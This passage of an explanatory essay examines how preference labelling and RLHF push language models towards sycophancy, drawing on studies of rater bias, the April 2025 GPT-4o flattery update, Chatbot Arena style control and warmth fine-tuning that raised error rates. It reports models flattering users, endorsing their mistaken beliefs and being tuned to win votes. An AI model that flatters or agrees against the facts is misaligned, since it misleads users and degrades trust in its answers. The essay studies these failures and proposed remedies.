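The labellers whose choices Buyl and colleagues analysed had never seen the principles they sometimes contradicted. But showing labellers the Spec would help only where its wording settles the question. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show anyone what to do in difficult cases. Almost every labeller would already reject a joke about a bereavement, so an example in which the assistant jokes about a ruined loaf of bread would be more useful.

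Retiring the style rules could increase or reduce labellers' influence, depending on what OpenAI now asks them to do. If it tells them to choose the answer they like, their own taste will replace the old examples. If it gives them a user's stated preferences and asks which answer fits, their own sense of humour will matter less, though they must still guess what the user would find funny. Chalkidis found that OpenAI no longer publishes its instructions to labellers, so outsiders can't tell which it does.

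## Do raters mistake a pleasing style for a good answer?

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. One model replied, "A very specific and delightful question!", and named James Dean. It added emojis, a story about the dog riding in Dean's Porsche, and a list of sources. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 analysis by LMArena, which runs the site, reprints this answer as an example of a very positive tone. The answer is almost certainly false, and the likelier owner is William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and is well known for keeping Dobermans.

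Suppose a labeller has to choose between this answer and a bare "William Shatner". A labeller who doesn't look up the dog can judge the two only by their style, and the first seems friendly and well informed. If enough labellers pick it, the reward model will learn to score a friendly wrong answer above a short correct one.

### Confident mistakes

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgements of which answers contained errors. Their overall preferences reflected many kinds of mistake, but gave too little weight to false statements and inconsistencies. The paper also reports early signs that RLHF makes models more assertive.

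In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and AI judges deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A factual error such as a false date is harder to spot than bad grammar, because the reader has to know the fact or look it up.

Labellers' preference for a pleasing style can cause harm even when they pay attention to accuracy. Suppose they catch many errors, and the reward model learns to give 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.6 for each step of warmth. A wrong answer that is two steps warmer than a correct one would then score 0.2 higher.

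| Answer | Correctness | Warmth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "William Shatner" | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| James Dean, two steps warmer | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| William Shatner, two steps warmer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The false answer scores 0.2 higher than the plain true one, so under the Bradley–Terry formula it wins 55% of comparisons. Training magnifies this lead. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, and the penalty for moving away from that model is 0.1, as in the houseplant example, the trained model gives the false one about 88% of the time.

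The third row is more encouraging, because a model that has learned about Shatner's dogs can give a correct answer warmly and score 2.2. Training will therefore push it towards an answer that is both true and pleasant. The preference for warmth is dangerous mainly when the model hasn't learned the answer, because sounding friendlier is then the easiest way to raise its score.

### When the user is wrong

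Agreement is a harder case than warmth. Suppose the visitor had added, "I think it was James Dean, but I'm not sure." A model can correct this mistake kindly, but if it agrees with the visitor, its answer will be wrong.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examines which features of an answer predicted labellers' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a regression. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so labellers' preferences for agreement and truth conflicted when a user was mistaken.

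*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that which pull wins depends on more than the number of votes for each side. The calculation uses only the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. It converts the agreeing answer's win rate in each pair into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, as in the houseplant example) and averages the results. If the average is above zero, a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will score agreement above correction on average.

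Suppose labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, for log-odds of 0.2 per pair. In a tenth pair the mistake is dangerous, and they choose the agreeing answer only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.6. The average is −0.28, so the reward model favours correction even though labellers slightly preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs. If the dataset includes a few pairs in which almost everyone rejects the agreeing answer, those pairs can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

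The damage from training also depends on the starting model, and is greatest where that model was unsure. With the 0.2 lead and the penalty from the earlier example, a model that agrees with the mistake half the time before training agrees 88% of the time afterwards. One that starts at 2% ends up at about 13%.

Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions, adding to each either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made endorsements more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Although corrections scored higher on most prompts, a model trained on these reward models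 would still have learned to endorse many errors.

Labellers might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Someone who thinks the dog was James Dean's will see the James Dean answer as correct. Shapira and colleagues therefore suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this.

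Later work suggests that labellers do favour answers that agree with the user, but only modestly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge rate how far each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In checks, the judge's verdicts matched human labels about 92% of the time.

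| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right, and agreeing was therefore appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery, is too simple.

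The one worrying exception was when users made an unjustified claim about morals or relationships. The more agreeable answer's winning margin was then 23 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 3 in Anthropic's data and −2 in Community Alignment. Arena voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were higher. The three projects differed in their participants, questions and instructions, so it isn't clear which of these made Community Alignment more resistant. The 59% figure is not reassuring for a developer, since a lead that produced only 55% was enough to cause problems in the worked example.

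Shapira and colleagues see their results as an argument for replacing human feedback with written rules or AI judges. But an AI judge can reintroduce the bias if its rules favour kindness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised these values, and again with rubrics that played them down. The model produced inappropriate agreement about 3 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised them. That is a small effect for values chosen because they seemed likely to increase agreement, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

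### Who likes being flattered?

The strongest evidence that people reward flattery comes from a study of advice about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but eleven language models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

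The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was either approving or critical.

After the real conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, participants rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Some described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

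One experiment also varied the manner of the reply, from warm and human to neutral and machine-like. The warm manner did not significantly change how good people thought the reply was, or how much they felt they were in the right. Instead, they mistook being told they had done nothing wrong for quality. Telling labellers to disregard a friendly tone would not have corrected this mistake.

The imagined disputes are closest to a labeller's job, because those participants had no quarrel of their own to defend. They still preferred the flattering reply. But Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so some participants may simply have disliked being told off. Nobody established who was right in the real quarrels, so the flattering chatbot's advice was not necessarily worse in every case.

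Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people want only so much agreement from a chatbot. They had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was inclined to do. For a version the researchers made more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

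The two results are consistent if people dislike criticism but also notice when a chatbot is too supportive. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already agree with users about as much as users like. In that case, training on labels would make a blunt model more flattering and a fawning model less so. Users may prefer more agreement when they ask for personal advice, because a quarrel with a friend threatens their self-image more than an investment decision does.

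### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that user approval can make a model sycophantic after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early view was that this signal and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

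Adding a thumbs signal can make training favour flattery even if the main signal stays in place. In a made-up example, the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 1.5 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.5 points. If each has half, the flattering reply leads by 0.25. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

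Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from the people Shapira and colleagues would trust least, because each user is judging an answer to their own question. Most users rate the answer straight away, before they can try the advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, the model did mostly well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users liked it, but this was weak reassurance, because testing whether users like a model can't detect harm caused by training it on their preferences.

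Some of the testers whose job was to talk to the model and judge its manner told OpenAI that it "felt" slightly off. The company says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But employees gave a different account to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They said the Model Behavior team had found the candidate, known internally as HH, too eager to validate users, and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the warnings.

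OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one asked, as a joke, about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

OpenAI then said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, and let testers' judgement outweigh good A/B results. It also planned to try some updates on volunteers first and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

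The promise about testers addresses the main failure, since a few experienced testers had noticed a problem that a much larger number of happy users had missed. Measuring long-term satisfaction is less certain to help. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users were also more likely to return to HH daily, so measuring loyalty over a longer period could still reward flattery. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, according to its chief executive, but going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

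The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer and less flattering GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Scoring correctness separately

One remedy is to have labellers score several qualities separately instead of giving a single verdict. For *HelpSteer* and *HelpSteer2*, Nvidia had them score each answer from 0 to 4 on five scales: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer who uses such data can decide how much each quality should count, and can subtract points for verbosity. None of the five scales covers warmth or humour, so a developer would have to add scales to train for those.

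Scoring warmth and correctness separately would make the earlier example easy to fix. If warmth also ran from 0 to 4 and each step added 0.6, warmth could give an answer a lead of at most 2.4. A true answer would then always beat a false one if correctness added more than 2.4. A veto, like the one in Huang and colleagues' rubrics, would have the same effect.

This works only if the correctness scores are right. The experiment with assertive answers suggests that style affects labellers even when they are looking for errors. A labeller who believes the story about James Dean's Porsche will give it 4 for correctness, and no choice of weights will fix that. It would be safer to have different people judge correctness and tone. A fact-checker could check a plain-prose rewrite of each answer against sources, while other labellers judged the tone of the original. This would cost more, and it wouldn't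 help much with advice about a quarrel, where there is often no fact to look up.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, subtracting points from answers that agree with a user who is wrong. They prove that, with the right penalty, training would not increase this kind of agreement and would otherwise change the result as little as possible. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect both the user's error and the model's agreement, which may be only implied. If the detection is inaccurate, the model could learn to contradict people who are right. The researchers have not yet tried their penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

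### Removing style from the votes

Chatbot Arena's organisers tried a statistical remedy, which they could apply to votes they already had. Their leaderboard used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each model a strength, so a model could rise by writing longer and more elaborately formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that started the site, adds style to the formula:

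P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths. The four z terms measure how much the two answers differ in length and in number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression estimates the strengths and the c coefficients together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, so it is no longer counted in the strengths.

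Each difference is a proportion of the two answers' total. For length, it is (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments models write in) therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length mattered far more than formatting. After LMSYS put the four differences on a common scale, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length on that scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Some rankings changed a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

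In 2025, LMArena added emojis and tone to its regression, using an AI judge to sort the tone of answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Some of that advantage could come from models that write cheerfully also giving better or longer answers. In the regression, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length, and emojis made almost no difference after controlling for the other variables.

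Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that this reflects users who asked the model to roast them and rewarded it for doing so properly. But the judge's instructions also class sarcasm as very negative, and the published example is a flat statement that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Because roasts, sarcasm and blunt corrections share one coefficient, a developer can't use it to learn whether people enjoy any of them.

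Meta's Llama 4 shows why a leaderboard needs some such correction. At the model's launch in April 2025, Meta advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick second on the Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version that people could download later entered the leaderboard at around 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters, and lists it among the models that dropped when LMArena controlled for style and tone. The two versions may also have differed in substance, so style doesn't necessarily account for all thirty places.

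Statistical control can also overcorrect, taking away credit that a model has earned. A maths answer that shows its working is longer and often better, and the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledges this and hoped to run randomised trials. The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought to measure. Neither version of the Arena's formula has a term for agreeing with the user, so a model could still gain votes by flattery.

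A developer could build the same terms into a reward model and leave them out when scoring answers. But if they want a warm or funny assistant, removing the effect of style would throw away the preferences they set out to collect. They would do better to write the pairs of answers themselves. Labellers could compare the Shatner answer in two tones, which would show which tone they like, and then compare the Shatner and James Dean answers in the same tone, which would show whether they can spot the mistake.

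## Does training for warmth, humour or personality make a model less accurate?

Ibrahim and colleagues made a model sound warmer by training it only on friendlier versions of ordinary answers, without rewarding it for pleasing anyone. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, the model replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Coughing can't stop a heart attack, and most models will say so.

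Developers have worried about such side effects since at least 2022, when OpenAI described an "alignment tax" on InstructGPT. After RLHF, the model did worse on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing text from the model's original training into the process. Anthropic reported in the same year that its small models did worse on standard tests after RLHF, while its larger ones did as well or better. Those results concerned the whole process of turning a model into an assistant, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether changing only a model's manner can make it less accurate.

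### The Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute started with 1,617 shared ChatGPT conversations. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 answers to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", without changing any facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. (The numbers before "B" give a model's size in billions of parameters.) They trained each model for ten passes through the data but tested the version saved after the second pass, because warmth rose little after that.

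The Oxford team measured warmth by checking whether GPT-2, an older model, assigned an answer a higher probability after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Shi and colleagues later found that the answer scoring higher on this formula was the one people considered more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the Oxford team also asked people, who found the trained models warmer too.

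Each model then answered questions from four tests in its own words. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and MedQA contains medical exam problems, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. The fourth test, Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched one human marker's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

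The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The researchers also repeated the questions with added text, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" or a statement that the user believed a wrong answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made, on average, than the originals.

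| User's message | Increase in errors, in points |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question with admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11 |
| Question with an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and expressions of closeness made no significant difference to the gap.

Only part of the 11-point increase for false beliefs reflects sycophancy, because the warm models also gave more wrong answers when the user expressed no belief. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated the increase at 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the user's mistake accounts for about 3.4 of the 11 points.

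### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

According to the paper's summary, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. That range describes the worse results, not the average. The earlier version of the study lists the gap for each model and each kind of message, and these gaps go from almost nothing to 27.5 points.

| Model | Question alone | Sad user | Sad user with a false belief |
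|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The researchers tested each of the five models on 18 kinds of message. The gap was at least 10 points in about a third of these 90 combinations, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, and exceeded 20 only with Qwen-32B.

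Sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llamas but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The average of 11.9 points is a reason to test a new model with sad users, but it doesn't predict how that model will react.

Across the five models, average accuracy on plain questions fell from about 81% to 75%, a drop of nearly 7 points, or 8% of the original accuracy. It would therefore be wrong to turn the headline into "30% less accurate". Even the worst result doesn't match that figure, as Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 77% to 49% when sad users stated a false belief, a drop of 28 points, or 36%.

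The same results look worse as a relative increase in errors, because the original models made fewer errors than correct answers. A rise in errors from 19% to 25% is an increase of about a third. Ibrahim and colleagues report a higher average relative increase, 60%, because they calculated it for each test separately and then averaged the four. Tests on which the original models rarely failed showed the largest relative increases. For example, a rise from 4% to 8% would be a 100% increase.

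### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on direct, unemotional "cold" versions of the same answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. On plain questions, Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. Training on the conversations therefore did little or no damage by itself to these three models. The researchers didn't run this test on Llama-8B or on Mistral-Small, which had lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

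GPT-4o could also have changed facts while rewriting the answers, which would have taught the models mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals, but even if all 50 were faithful, the sample can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%, or 220 of the 3,667 answers. The cold models are better evidence against this problem. GPT-4o made their training answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most false facts from the first rewrite would have remained, yet the cold models did about as well as the original models, or better.

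The warm rewrites may still have weakened some corrections. "I can see why you'd hope coughing would help" contains no false fact, but it is a much weaker answer than "No, coughing won't help". The instructions for the warm version asked for validation and reassurance, and those for the cold version told GPT-4o to remove them. One warm Mistral-Small answer told the user "You're absolutely right" and then gave the wrong name for the politician who stepped down as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The models may have learned to avoid contradicting people as well as to sound friendly. If so, a developer might be able to teach a model to sound friendly while still correcting people.

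Answer length explains very little of the warm models' higher error rate. Their answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But a difference of 100 characters changed the error rate by only 0.32 points, and after the researchers adjusted for length, the warm models' error rate was still 6.99 points higher.

The warm models also kept most of their general ability. They did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the smallest model, Llama-8B, fell from 63.8% to 55.2% and GPT-4o from 84.3% to 82.2%, while the other three stayed level or improved slightly. The larger models evidently still knew a great deal but were worse at using it in conversation, a problem that a developer who ran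 only tests like these would have missed. The multiple-choice format may matter here, since a model that has to choose between A, B, C and D can't add reassurance to its answer.

The scoring may have favoured the original Llamas, because the researchers excluded answers in which a model declined to help, except on Disinfo. The original Llama-70B declined 633 medical questions and the warm version only 50. If those questions were harder than average, the warm model was scored on a harder set. This can't explain the main result, because the original Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B seldom declined, and those two models lost the most accuracy on plain questions after warmth training.

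Finally, the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, without training them. The effects were weaker and less consistent. Qwen-32B's accuracy on plain questions fell by 4 points, and by 9 when the user held a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by 4 points. Shi and colleagues gave nearly the same instruction to two other models and also got mixed results. GPT-4o-mini's score in mathematics fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, but a small Llama's rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer instruction helped it to organise its reasoning. The same Llama's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. A model can be both warm and accurate, but it is hard to predict how telling it to be warm will affect its accuracy.

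### A second team, with a different control

Cold answers have a style of their own, so they aren't a neutral comparison. Shi and colleagues used warm answers alongside unedited ChatGPT answers, which are closer to neutral. Their dataset of 15,870 conversations was nearly ten times the size of Oxford's, and their three models had about 8 billion parameters each. The table shows the average change across the three models on tests related to Oxford's.

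| Test | After training on original answers | After training on warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −3.3 points | +5.0 points |

Warmth made almost no difference to results on the first three tests, and all three models were more honest under pressure when trained on the warm answers than on the original ones. In these small models, most of the damage came from the conversations and the training rather than the tone.

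The experiments differ in several ways, so this result may not contradict Oxford's. Oxford's cold models were much larger, and Shi and colleagues used far more data. They also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice and accepted only exact matches on TriviaQA, whereas the Oxford models answered freely and a judge read the whole answer. Oxford's own multiple-choice test also found little damage in the larger models. Llama-8B, the Oxford model closest in size to those Shi and colleagues used, fits their account. Warmth training barely changed its accuracy on plain questions, but its general knowledge suffered, as it might have after any fine-tuning.

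The Oxford study is still the better evidence about larger models in conversation. Training a large model on the untouched answers and marking what it writes in its own words would settle the disagreement, but neither team did this.

Both teams mainly trained models to imitate examples, but commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, which Shi and colleagues tried once. They had a small Qwen model reply to people describing emotional situations. An AI judge, which had no reference answers to check against, rewarded the replies for empathy and, to a lesser extent, for other qualities including accuracy. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its score on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure from 26% to 20%, while its medical and mathematical scores held up. This was a single run of one model, and the team didn't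 test rewarding a different style, so the result can't show that rewarding empathy caused the declines.

Maiya and colleagues' open version of character training mostly preserved scores on standard tests, which is consistent with the Oxford study. No user in those tests is sad or suggests a wrong answer, and scores on Oxford's general tests barely changed either. On TruthfulQA, which both teams used, one of Maiya's models dropped 7 points, close to the Oxford average of 8.4, though the other two did better.

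### Newer models

The Oxford models all date from 2024. *FIGS* (2026) tests eight much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. Of these, 390 check for sycophancy and 110 check whether the assistant gives support the user deserves. With ordinary instructions, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold, and seven of the eight withheld deserved support in at most 5.5% of cases.

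An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them significantly more likely to withhold warranted support. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two of them more likely to withhold it, so the wording of the first instruction wasn't the only cause.

These results are about the effects of instructions, not training, and don't measure factual accuracy. But they show that even very capable models have trouble being kind and candid at the same time. A developer who counted only flattery would conclude that the accuracy instruction had worked completely.

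### Humour is untested

Nobody seems to have published a test of factual accuracy before and after training a model to be funny. Maiya and colleagues reported no ability tests for their humorous and sarcastic personas. Larson measured predicted laughter, and Ajayi and Mitra compared how funny jokes were. One joke from the version of the model that Ajayi and Mitra trained on a comedian's work calls the congressman Cory Mills "she", a mistake that a funniness score can easily miss.

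The findings about warmth may not apply to humour. If warm models make mistakes partly because they avoid contradicting people, a sarcastic model might do better, since sarcasm often involves contradicting people. The cold models are some evidence that bluntness doesn't harm accuracy. But jokes exaggerate and invent, and a model trained to say untrue things for effect might start doing so in serious answers. The joke "Coughing will help about as much as applauding" still gives the right answer, but "Your heart just wants to be heard" could leave a frightened reader unsure what to do.

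A developer could settle much of this cheaply by fine-tuning one copy of a model on ordinary answers and another on humorous rewrites of them, then testing both copies on the Oxford questions. The markers would need a rule that jokes nobody could believe don't count as errors.

### How far a habit spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give reason to doubt that developers can protect a model's medical answers by training a personality only on harmless subjects, such as small talk. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on deliberately flattering advice about law or medicine, then measured how often the models flattered people who asked about other subjects, such as money, security and sport. In separate runs, they did the same with unsafe advice.

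The rate of the bad habit in the trained subject predicted its rate elsewhere:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so a rate of 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The researchers estimated α and β from their results.

For flattery, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so the habit spread almost completely. A model that flattered users in 84% of its legal answers would also flatter them in about 84% of its financial answers. The relationship was also consistent between models. When the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the others, the line typically explained 94% of the variation.

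Unsafe advice spread less, and the researchers could limit the spread further by choosing which of a model's layers to train. β for DIY advice was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If α were −1 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 36% of the time with the first slope and 26% with the second. Choosing later layers did not have this effect on flattery.

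The training data in this study was much more flattering than a friendly rewrite of an ordinary answer. It is unknown whether a slight reluctance to contradict people, or factual errors, would spread from one subject to another in the same way. But if a set of warm examples does teach flattery, keeping medical questions out of the set probably won't keep flattery out of medical answers. Because the pattern is regular, a developer can measure flattery in one subject and get a good estimate for others.

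### Better training examples

The most obvious remedy is to check the rewritten answers before training on them. Checking only facts would probably achieve little, because the cold models did well after training on answers derived from the warm ones. A checker should also compare how firmly each version corrects the user, and reject a rewrite that turns "coughing won't help" into "coughing might not be the whole answer". None of these experiments compared filtered with unfiltered data, so nobody knows how much accuracy filtering would recover. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but this is also untested.

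There is more evidence for mixing in factual material, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 examples that covered mathematics, logic, law, medicine and safety as well as emotional support. Even when every answer in the set was warm, none of their three models lost more than 3 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA or MedQA. The set included some of MedQA's training questions, so the models had been trained on questions like those in that test, but it included none from TriviaQA or TruthfulQA.

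The mixture may not be the only reason this set did less damage. The set was also less than a third of the size of the more damaging one, and shorter training usually changes a model less. The mixture also didn't protect honesty under pressure, which still fell in all three models after training on the warm version. Factual examples seem to help a model keep its knowledge, but they don't teach it to answer in line with that knowledge when a prompt is written to pressure it into saying otherwise.

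### Rewarding style only when the answer is right

In reinforcement learning, a developer can withhold the reward for warmth whenever an answer is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a perfectly warm manner earns b bonus points. The model can handle questions about heart attacks in two ways. If it answers plainly, it is right 90% of the time and scores 0.2 out of 1 for warmth. If it avoids contradicting anyone, it is right 70% of the time and scores 0.9 for warmth.

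If the developer pays for warmth regardless, the average reward is:

chance of being right + b × warmth

If the developer pays for warmth only in correct answers, it is:

chance of being right × (1 + b × warmth)

| Bonus b | Paid regardless: plain | Paid regardless: reassuring | Paid only if right: plain | Paid only if right: reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0.35 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
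| 1 | 1.10 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 1.33 |

The model starts to prefer the reassuring manner when the bonus, b, passes 0.29 if the developer gives it whether or not the answer is correct, and 0.44 if the developer gives it only for correct answers. With a bonus of 0.35, the model therefore learns the reassuring manner under the first rule but not the second. With a bonus of 1, it learns the reassuring manner under both rules, because the extra warmth in the correct answers more than makes up for the larger number of wrong ones. The condition lets a developer give a larger bonus for warmth without losing accuracy, but only up to a point that the developer has to find by testing.

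The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Factual recall fell in the reinforcement learning run that had no such condition, but nobody has repeated the run with one. The veto in Huang and colleagues' rubrics works on the same principle. The method also requires checking whether an answer is right, which is possible for questions about heart attacks but often not for advice about a quarrel.

### Testing with sad and mistaken users

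Standard tests missed most of the damage in the Oxford models, so a developer should also test the situations that revealed it. That means asking each question alone, with an emotional remark, with a false belief and with both, and comparing the new model with the old one each time. This need not take much work, as the Oxford team wrote five sentences for each mood or situation and attached them to existing questions at random.

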